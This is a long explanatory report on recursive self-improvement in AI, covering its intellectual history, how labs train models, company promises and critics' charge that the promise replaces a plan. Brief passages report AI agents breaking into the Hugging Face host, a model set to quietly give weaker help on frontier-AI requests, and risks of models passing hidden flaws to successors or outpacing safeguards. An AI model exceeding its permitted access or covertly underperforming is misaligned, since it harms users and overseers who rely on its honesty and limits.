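# Recursive self-improvement in AI: a credible source of new ideas or a way of putting off the plan?

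## What recursive self-improvement means and how AI models are improved today

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. AI companies expect it to produce research ideas that their own staff have not had. Critics say the companies are using this expectation as a substitute for the ideas and plans they should have. This report examines how far the evidence supports either view.

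For most of its history RSI was a thought experiment, but that has changed. The magazine Foom reported that academic and corporate researchers would hold the first formal workshop on the subject in April 2026, at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. It said the organisers expected more than 500 people, but one organiser, Mingchen Zhuge, described RSI as being at an early stage.

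### The intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more on one with the latent intelligence of a baby. They would educate this second machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If there were a ceiling, people would have very useful retrieval and translation machines but no intelligence explosion.

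Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, gave the argument the form that people still quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. The rest takes four moves:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any human designer.
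3. If humans designed that machine, then a better designer than humans can design something better than that machine.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, so the step repeats, and an "intelligence explosion" follows.

Good left the third move unstated. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, supplies it. Good concluded that people would have no need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, on one condition: it had to be "docile enough" to explain to them how they could control it. (Chalmers's own quotation of the passage stops just before that condition.)

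The argument depends most on its fourth step, which assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks it is the best place for an opponent to attack. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Improvement would then never stop, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it started.

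Chalmers records that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, expected an intelligence explosion by 2021. Both predictions were wrong. This is a reason to distrust the forecasters' timing, but it is much weaker evidence against the argument, which contains no dates.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Yudkowsky with popularising it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, used it to describe a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. He distinguished between weak and strong self-improvement. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays the same while the material it works on gets richer. His example is human culture, in which people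 have accumulated knowledge at an accelerating pace with essentially unchanged brains. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements make the improver itself more capable.

Yudkowsky expected strong recursive self-improvement (RSI) to start modestly. A young system would have to work on small parts of itself, using "simple and clear-cut performance metrics" set by its programmers, who would drive most of the progress in the early stages. He wrote that RSI was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Whether it ever took off would depend on what he called the ladder question, which is whether each round of improvements reveals enough new ones to make the next round possible.

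Yudkowsky had a precedent of sorts in EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify themselves. He judged its results unprecedented, though controversial and perhaps a little exaggerated, and noted that later AI projects reused almost none of its design. A small amount of academic work continued. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the types of self-improving software and the limits that computation places on them.

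Good described a machine that designs its successor, and Yudkowsky described one that rewrites itself. Current practice in AI companies is mostly closer to Good's version, in that the current model helps people produce the code, data and tests they use to train the next one. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in RSI is. For now, the most natural answer is the whole company, including its people, models and computers.

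### How companies train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers feed the network huge amounts of text and code, and it predicts each next fragment. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The average prediction error is called the loss. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and researchers can forecast fairly well how far the loss will fall as they add computing power and data, at least over a limited range.

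A newly pretrained model continues text. Further training teaches it to carry out tasks, and one method is especially important for RSI: reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The model attempts a problem several times, and a program marks each attempt, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known answer. Training then makes the patterns in the successful attempts more likely. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. He accepts that the gain is real, but not that it shows models advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Much of the dispute about RSI depends on how far skill on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, which is an empirical question.

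Companies can improve their next model by using more computing power, finding or generating better data, or improving their methods. Improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress, and it allows the same capability to be reached with less computing power. The standard example is image recognition, where the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, has fallen about threefold a year.

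*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, gives rough estimates for three factors behind the growth in "effective compute". Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3, though one newer estimate of efficiency growth for modern models is nearer 6. The lower figures multiply to 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth. Each factor is highly uncertain. Research on training methods, including any done by an AI system, directly improves only algorithmic efficiency. Counted in doublings, the other two factors account for a little over half of the growth in that calculation.

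### One turn of the research loop

AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI models, is a loop of six steps. A small invented example shows what each step involves.

1. *Choose a question.* A team asks whether its pretraining recipe wastes computing power towards the end of a run. It could have asked a hundred other things.
2. *Propose an idea.* The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the current recipe lowers it gradually throughout. Someone suggests holding it steady and then lowering it steeply near the end.
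3. *Implement it.* An engineer or an AI coding agent changes a few lines of the training program and checks that everything else still behaves as before.
4. *Run the experiment.* The team trains small models under the old schedule and the new one, at several sizes, and repeats each run from different random starting weights.
5. *Judge the result.* Suppose the new schedule reaches the same loss with 4% less computing power. Is that more than the variation between repeated runs? Does the saving shrink as the models get larger? Did the old schedule get as much careful tuning as the new one?
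6. *Build what works into the next model.* The team adopts the schedule for a far more expensive run, together with other changes that nobody has tried in combination at that scale.

If savings of 4% multiplied cleanly, which in practice they often do not, twenty-seven of them would produce a threefold gain, equal to a year of algorithmic progress at the rate above. According to Genewein and colleagues, the field has advanced in roughly this way, with most of the improvement coming from many incremental changes that stack up and less from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

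A computer can check some of these steps far more easily than others. It can run the code's tests and calculate the loss, which is an automatic score, meaning a measure of success that needs no human judgement. No such score exists for whether the team picked a question worth asking. Judging the result falls in between, because the loss shows whether the schedule saved computing power in small models but not whether it will in a large one. The work is open-ended research when the investigator must also choose the hypotheses and decide what evidence would settle them. The experiment itself needs chips and time, whether a person or an AI had the idea.

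### Three claims that share a name

People use "RSI" for claims of very different strength. The assistance claim is that AI speeds up researchers who still direct the work. The autonomy claim is that an AI system, called an automated researcher, can carry a research project from question to result without human direction. The feedback claim is that each generation of models speeds up work on the next enough for the improvement to sustain itself.

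Most of the striking figures in public concern assistance. Salvaggio cites one from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, which put Claude's share of the code merged into its own codebase at 80% in May 2026. Suppose that is exactly right. Writing code is mostly the implementation step. If implementation took 40% of a project's time and AI made it ten times faster, the project would finish in 64% of the time it used to take, which is a speed-up of about 1.6. Instant coding would only raise that to about 1.7, because someone still has to choose the question, wait for the experiment and make sense of the outcome. (The 40% is an assumption, and the sum leaves out a real benefit: when code is cheap, researchers can try experiments that they would otherwise have skipped.)

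Yudkowsky anticipated this situation in 2002, when he described a stage in which the AI does a significant portion of the work while overall progress is "driven almost entirely by the creativity of the programmers". A high share of AI-written code is as consistent with that stage as with any more advanced one, so we can't distinguish the stages from that figure alone.

Autonomy would not guarantee feedback either. An automated researcher might work without supervision and still find improvements that get smaller each time, as in Chalmers's halving series, or that take more computing power to find than they save. Some feedback can also exist with people in charge of every project. Genewein and colleagues think the effects of recursive improvement would arguably be largest with fully automated research, but they point out that it can take more modest forms, such as models creating or curating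 better training data for their successors. They consider it plausible that this already happens. Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much computing power each one takes.

Chalmers's argument requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, and he suggests that programming ability might be one. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with it, and he expects some, such as wisdom, to correlate less well than others. So recursive self-improvement could make AI systems ever better at programming AI systems without equally improving their judgment about which research is worth doing.

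### What counts as a new idea

People often disagree about whether AI can have new research ideas because they use the word "idea" for different things. The most modest kind is tuning or recombination, which means adjusting a known method or joining two of them. The learning-rate schedule is an example. A new method within the current approach changes how researchers train or run large neural networks, but still relies on networks trained on data. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a new method when researchers first applied it to language models. A new approach replaces the current one entirely, as networks that learn from data replaced programs of hand-written rules in much of AI. The boundaries between these categories are unclear. The transformer is hard to classify, but it probably counts as a very consequential new method because it was still a network trained on data.

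RSI does not need all of these equally. If algorithmic progress consists mostly of small changes, a system that could only tune and recombine might still improve the current approach a great deal, and the absence of an AI-made breakthrough would not refute the companies' claims. Promising that AI will find whatever comes after the current approach is much bolder. Genewein and colleagues list paradigm shifts and recursive improvement as separate pathways to superintelligence that might run in parallel, so even a report that takes RSI seriously does not simply assume that recursive improvement will produce a paradigm shift.

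Tuning can also run out of improvements to find. In one of the early stages Yudkowsky describes, a system searches for improvements to itself. Extra computing power sometimes helps it find more, but linear gains require exponentially more computing power, and the kinds of improvement it can find stay limited. Its improvements make it clever enough to open up a new region of possible designs only at a later stage. Yudkowsky also warned that a system able to invent and test new algorithms may still invent worse ones than its programmers do.

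## What AI companies say self-improvement will deliver

The term RSI "erupted on social media" in June 2026 after Anthropic reported how much of its code Claude was writing, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noticed that OpenAI published a long post about RSI in September without spelling out the abbreviation.

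AI companies make two kinds of promises about self-improvement. The first is that AI will do familiar kinds of research much faster, and the second is that it will find methods or theories that human researchers have not found. Companies give dates mostly for promises about carrying out research and leave most promises about new ideas undated.

### OpenAI's intern and its automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first deadline. The company defines an "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled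 researcher a few days.

This is a fairly careful claim about assistance. If a task is well defined, somebody has already chosen the question and probably the idea too, which leaves the intern to write the code, run the experiment and perhaps analyse the outcome. The definition sets no success rate for tasks lasting several days. OpenAI says it reached the goal "according to our measurements", which include an AI classifier that sorts agents' work sessions into successes and failures. It calls the measurement effort preliminary. OpenAI also thinks the law should require AI companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly.

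The March 2028 target is much vaguer. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people would consider right). Supervision could mean approving every experiment, in which case the system would be a better intern, or reading a report once a month, in which case it would be close to an automated researcher in the sense of the autonomy claim. OpenAI gave no task length or success rate for this target in the post, so it's hard to say what would count as missing it.

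OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, help solve alignment and produce defences against dangerous AI systems. Its staff are writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company doubts that overall progress will speed up as much, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may run short. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

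OpenAI's chief scientist went further on the same day. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that unpublished internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI, and that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development over the next few years.

Pachocki thinks computing power drives progress in AI, and he sees new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make as they scale up. On this view, automated research is "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", and OpenAI doesn't need to know which ideas are coming because it expects to find them by giving automated researchers large computers to experiment on. The position is coherent, but it makes the promise of self-improvement depend on hardware. If good ideas tend to follow access to computing power, a large number of automated researchers sharing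 a fixed supply of chips should find fewer ideas than one would expect from their number.

Pachocki comes closest to promising an idea that his own staff lack when he discusses safety. He writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, one that would explain how a trained model will behave in situations unlike its training. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". He wants the increasingly automated research process to concentrate on new insights, algorithms and theories for alignment, but he sets no date for any of them. He also reports that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify, which weakens the case for expecting a theory from this process.

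### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) defines RSI more strictly, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Favaro and Clark write that "we are not there yet" and that RSI is not inevitable, but that it could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They describe three ways things could go.

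In one scenario, progress that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve and stalls, either because chips and electricity run short or because scaling up training doesn't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Even then, they expect a company of 100 people to be able to do more and more of the work of 1,000 as businesses adopt today's models. They consider a stall unlikely because every capability they can measure has so far stayed on the same curve.

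In another, efficiency gains compound. AI systems do most of the development work while people set the research directions and judge the results, and 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark think this is probably where things are heading. They caution that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which is known in computing as Amdahl's law. (This is why instant coding made the project in the earlier calculation only about 1.7 times faster.) Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

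In the last future, full RSI, AI systems build their successors. The pace depends on computing power and on how quickly the systems find efficiencies, and people mostly move to oversight and verification. Favaro and Clark call this plausible if current trends continue and AI systems also develop the capacities behind "transformative human ingenuity", which is a large condition.

They give no date or probability for any of these futures. Their dated claims are about the length of tasks AI systems can handle. If the trend holds, in 2026 these systems could handle tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

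They address the objection that people still choose what to work on, and that this choice matters most. Their cautious answer is that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, they argue, each researcher can direct far more work than before. Their bolder answer is that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. They admit it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can produce it.

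The cautious answer is that AI will speed up research, and it is the better supported of the two. Favaro and Clark say this implies "compounding acceleration", but a speedup doesn't necessarily compound. If every researcher directs ten times as much work, output might rise as much as tenfold, but only once. For the gain to compound, the extra work has to produce models that keep raising that multiple, and this feedback claim needs its own evidence.

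They write that if progress stalls because scaling can't produce research judgement, restarting it would take a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer. An AI system without that judgement seems poorly placed to find the idea, so people would probably have to.

In May 2026 Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. This is a personal forecast, not a company target. A model might train its successor unaided using methods that people invented, which would be a remarkable feat of engineering with few new ideas in it. Clark's date is only months from OpenAI's, but his forecast, as Axios words it, doesn't include the human supervisors that OpenAI's target keeps.

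### The start-ups, Google DeepMind and Meta

Some of the boldest language comes from start-ups. Richard Socher's company, Recursive Superintelligence, promises to automate ideation, implementation and validation, which make up most of the research loop. Promising to automate ideation is openly promising new ideas. The company aims to use AI to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs" and has raised $650 million, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The 50,000 figure sounds like a quantity of labour, and it doesn't show whether the system would think of anything that 50,000 human researchers would not.

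The Information also mentions Inherent, which is pursuing RSI and raised $50 million, and the confusingly named Ricursive, which raised $300 million to build AI tools for designing chips. Ricursive is working on a different part of the problem, because better chips would give more computing power per dollar, whereas better training methods raise algorithmic efficiency.

Google DeepMind's report on superintelligence includes recursive improvement as only one of its pathways, and reads more like analysis than a promise. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. This was a single remark about agents in general, and it doesn't rule out OpenAI having built its research intern. But his company has a great deal to gain from fast progress, so his disappointment is stronger evidence than an outside sceptic's doubts.

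### What investors hear

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. On 10 November it set a price range that would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It began its roadshow, a series of presentations to potential shareholders, the same day.

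A much-quoted passage about "compute multipliers" comes from a section of the roadshow video in which the co-founder Tom Brown appears, on Anthropic's approach to computing. Willison found no official transcript and made one with speech-recognition software, so the exact wording depends on that transcript.

A compute multiplier is an improvement that lets a company train the same model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units needs 25. Alternatively, the company can spend all 100 units and get a model that would previously have taken 400. Anthropic tells investors that multipliers stack, so that

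total effective compute = physical computing power × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier *n*

"Compute multipliers" is another name for algorithmic progress. The new part is the forecast that "Claude will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself", which would make their number grow faster and faster. The passage gives no date for this.

Finding more multipliers does not guarantee faster progress, because their size matters as much as their number. Suppose a company finds four multipliers of 1.5 in a year. If they combine cleanly, effective compute rises about fivefold. If Claude found eight of the same size the next year, effective compute would rise nearly twenty-six-fold. But if the easy improvements go first and those eight are worth only about 1.22 each, the gain is about fivefold again, and the company progresses no faster even though Claude found twice as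 many multipliers.

The passage also does not distinguish speed from new ideas. A multiplier measures only how much computing power an improvement saves, so a better learning-rate schedule counts, as would a replacement for the transformer if it saved computing power. Anthropic could therefore keep this promise entirely through tuning and recombination. Investors who take "discover" to mean a scientific breakthrough are assuming more than the definition requires.

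As Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the prospectus makes RSI more central to the business than the video does. He concluded that "closing the loop" is the core business plan and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Pachocki makes a similar argument for OpenAI, which steers its research towards RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

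Anthropic also warns investors, giving 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risk factors. One is that models could pass on flaws to the models they help build, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. Another is that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, so these passages are weak evidence that Anthropic expects such outcomes. The roadshow video is a sales pitch, so its optimistic claims are weak evidence too.

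In an amended version of the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it may soon reach its own threshold of "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch story. The company has not found that any current model exceeds the threshold, but it is still evaluating the data. Anthropic makes this assessment itself, and it concedes that it has sometimes been slow to notice such an acceleration and could fail to recognise one in time.

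It also told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. This can be consistent with the video, since Claude might find multipliers alone while people decide which ones to adopt. But someone who had only watched the video would probably expect Claude to work more independently than that.

### The same companies on the dangers

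In September 2026, a few weeks before the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of the industry to join any slowdown.

Anthropic had taken much the same position in June. Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that they would expect Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did too. They thought a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, which went further than what they wrote.

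OpenAI published its progress report and a warning from its chief scientist, Pachocki, on the same weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

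A technology can be both valuable and dangerous, but the promise and the warning both assume that RSI will work, so the warnings aren't separate evidence that it will. The warnings may even help to sell shares. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards greater AI autonomy even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

The companies have held back some of their own work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and its own figures show how hard it is to slow research this way. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of what was freed went to other models.

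In June, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would quietly give other people less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and dropped the policy after researchers objected, as Willison records. Willison quotes one critic, Jeremy Howard, who argued that a company that has the best model and wants to slow RSI should stop using that model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard does not want a slowdown himself. He objected that Anthropic had kept the fastest route to RSI for its own staff.

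## The charge that the promise replaces a plan

AI companies have problems they don't yet know how to solve. Their models learn little from experience on the job, nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and it is unclear how to train good research judgement. When a company is asked for its plan and says that a future AI system will solve the problem, it is deferring. Critics charge that AI companies now defer because they have run out of ideas of their own.

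The strongest form of the charge is that the promise gives outsiders little information. An outsider can find fault with a step in a plan, but a company could defer any problem to future AI whether it had a hundred promising ideas or none. Hearing it do so should therefore leave people about as confident in the company as they were before.

The technology critic Zitron makes this charge bluntly in *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 1)*. He thinks RSI is a sign that the companies are "kind of giving up", and he expects it to become the next hot topic as everyone runs out of ideas other than "what if the AI came up with the ideas for us". *泡沫将裂？* ("Is the bubble about to burst?"), a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous Chinese writer 不懂经也叔的Rust, argues that the most expensive thing in AI is the story that keeps everyone willing to pay for it.

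The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gave a more technical version of the charge, which he has since abandoned. People who expected rapid progress had told him that companies only needed to train a superhuman AI researcher, and millions of copies would then work out how to make AI learn efficiently from experience. Patel compared this to the old joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but will "make it up in volume". He found it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would find the learning algorithm that people have failed to find for most of a century.

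But people mostly make the charge informally. A reader commenting on a post in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, paraphrased Anthropic's June report as "We did nothing new but we need more of your money". Marcus used the phrase "pre-IPO marketing" in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, but he was referring to the companies' interest in a slowdown, not to RSI.

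### Two earlier deferrals

In the spring of 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman on stage how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman said "we have no idea". He said OpenAI had made investors a soft promise that, once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". When the audience laughed, Altman said they could laugh, but this was what he actually believed would happen. The wording comes from Merchant's report on AI business models for the AI Now Institute. *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (Levine, 2025) quotes part of the exchange in almost the same words.

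Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman was being earnest. Investors in the 2010s had grown used to funding companies that promised enormous scale and had no clear route to profit, so OpenAI could do without a business model for a while. It then released ChatGPT, customers paid for it, and by 2024 the company was projecting $3.4 billion in annualised revenue. The deferral did OpenAI no obvious harm, but people found the business model, not a machine.

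OpenAI made a more serious attempt in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and its first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

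This deferral came with a plan. The team would develop a training method that worked even when people could not judge a model's answers, check whether the resulting system was aligned, and then deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether the checks could detect them. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4. The stronger model performed much better than its weak supervisor, though worse than it could with good supervision.

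Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised fifth.

The plan ended before anyone found out whether it would work, so its end is poor evidence that automated alignment research is impossible. It is better evidence that deferring is risky in practice, because the people who have to build the future system compete for chips with products that earn money today. The plan's four years would have ended in July 2027. OpenAI now aims to have an automated researcher that can help with alignment by March 2028, about eight months after it had planned to finish the work itself.

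### What would count as RSI

Critics have a good case that the term RSI is too loose to test. In May 2026, TechCrunch's *RSI Is the New AGI* compared it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an older and equally vague term for AI that can do whatever a person can. DeepLearning.AI later ran an article with the same title. Willison had the same thought when he read OpenAI's September posts about RSI: "I think it's their new AGI".

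Journalists have used the term for at least three different things:

- Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied it to models that go on learning after their training ends.
- Digi24's *Motivele pentru care cercetătorii în domeniul AI continuă să construiască sisteme*, a Romanian summary of a Business Insider article, applied it to a remark by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that the company's largest models can now train smaller ones and save it money. This is close to the reverse of a model building a more capable successor.
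- Daily Sabah wrote in June that OpenAI predicted RSI by March 2028, and described RSI as AI designing its successors with little human involvement. OpenAI's September post gives that date to a researcher working under human supervision.

Whether RSI has already happened depends on Salvaggio's question of what the "self" is. If the self is the whole company, RSI is already happening, but it was also happening when programmers first used compilers to write better compilers. If the self is the model, RSI has not happened, because no AI can yet make a complete, improved copy of itself, according to Schlak's (2026) article for Der Spiegel, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*. A company that never says which it means can claim that RSI is happening and let its audience imagine a model that makes improved copies of itself.

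The reply is that stricter definitions exist, and Anthropic's own June report used one. In TechCrunch's *RSI Is the New AGI*, Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, said that RSI in the classic sense means "no humans needed", and that using AI tools for as much research as possible doesn't qualify. She pointed to three milestones proposed by Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models. An AI system reaches *adequacy* if research would continue without any people, even if it became slower and worse. It reaches *parity* when an AI-only research effort is as good as a human-only one, and *supremacy* when AI alone does better than people and AI working together.

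Cotra wrote that she would not be "totally shocked" if AI had already reached adequacy, and that parity would lead to supremacy within about a year. Her definitions are useful because they make both claims specific enough to be wrong. They are awkward to apply, since no company will do without its researchers for six months to run the test, but a claim can be hard to test without being meaningless. The looseness is a much better reason to ask a company which milestone it means than to doubt that any company will reach one.

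### Money and stock-market listings

The timing does look convenient. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that the two companies each published a paper calling for a slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed for a stock-market listing, all within a fortnight in June 2026. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised its $650 million within a few months, evidently with a general direction but not much public detail. Schlak found its founders guarded about exactly how they intend to proceed, and the company's website says they will take inspiration from evolution.

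But a company that sincerely believed in RSI would behave in much the same way. It would think progress depended on computing power and raise as much money as it could to buy it. Fundraising is therefore weak evidence of whether a company believes what it says about RSI.

Some of what the companies say would also be a strange way to sell shares. Altman told OpenAI's staff that a faster takeoff in RSI could make it "advantageous to delay an IPO", in a message that The Information reported and Zitron quotes. Zitron treats this as a potential excuse for a delay that OpenAI's finances might require anyway. He may be right, but his theory then explains too much, since it can account for talk of RSI both as a way to sell shares before a listing and as an excuse for postponing one.

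Anthropic's staff have puzzled Wall Street more. Shortly before what could be the largest listing in history, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both companies, dismissed the fears as nonsense. Digi24, which reported Wall Street's confusion, offers recruitment as one explanation. Many AI researchers come from universities and want to do good, so they may find it easier to join a company that says it is protecting the world than one that says it will make them rich. On this account, the talk serves the company's interests by appealing to the people it wants to hire, though many of those repeating it may believe it.

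Outside observers of Anthropic's claims tend to see both commercial motive and sincere belief in them. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June report. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* noted that any market leader would like its rivals to stop catching up, but judged that Anthropic's leaders, who have worried about uncontrolled AI for years, "seem sincere".

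### Dates that can move

Putting off a plan is easiest to defend when the promised date can always move. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates for an intelligence explosion passed without one. Companies can also describe RSI as having begun but not yet arrived. Altman wrote in 2025 of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, and it is hard to say what evidence could show that no such early version existed.

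The companies can reply that they have set some deadlines they could be seen to miss. OpenAI set one of September 2026 for its research intern and would have been embarrassed by an obvious failure, although it judged the result itself. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist and co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, told Schlak in July that he saw about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Those odds are surprisingly modest, given that he has just raised money to build one. Anthropic's Jack Clark is far more confident, although he and Clune may have different systems in mind.

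One outcome can't refute a probability, but it can make it less credible. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of self-improving AI by mid-2031 at 5%, against Clune's 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the sceptic will have given that outcome 95% and Clune 50%, so the odds should shift towards the sceptic by a factor of about 1.9. If it does arrive, they should shift towards Clune by a factor of ten. A missed date would be mild evidence against the optimists, and several in a row would be fairly strong evidence. These comparisons require people to agree beforehand on what would count as self-improving AI, so the vagueness of the term is a bigger problem than the shifting dates.

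Predicted dates can also move closer. In December 2025 Patel expected human-like AI within "the next decade or two". By November 2026 he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it plausible as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). One commentator changing his mind is not much evidence about AI, but it is a counterexample to the claim that the date only ever recedes.

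### Naming a research direction

Zitron complains that the companies talk about RSI "instead of talking about things" that their thousands of researchers are doing. Taken literally, this is wrong. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in January that Google was looking into models that keep learning in everyday use after training. This research direction addresses the weakness that Patel thought most important. Anthropic has told investors about its strategy of running Claude on four families of chips. Adding a new family used to take dozens of engineers several months, but Anthropic says its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days. That is a specific plan too, though for getting computing power rather than for a new kind of learning.

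Companies also have an ordinary reason to keep quiet about their ideas, since rivals would copy them. Salvaggio notes that when METR studied Anthropic's research this autumn, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help other companies. A company's silence about its next idea is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't have one. But silence also prevents outsiders from checking, so a company that wants their trust has to accept that they may reasonably withhold it.

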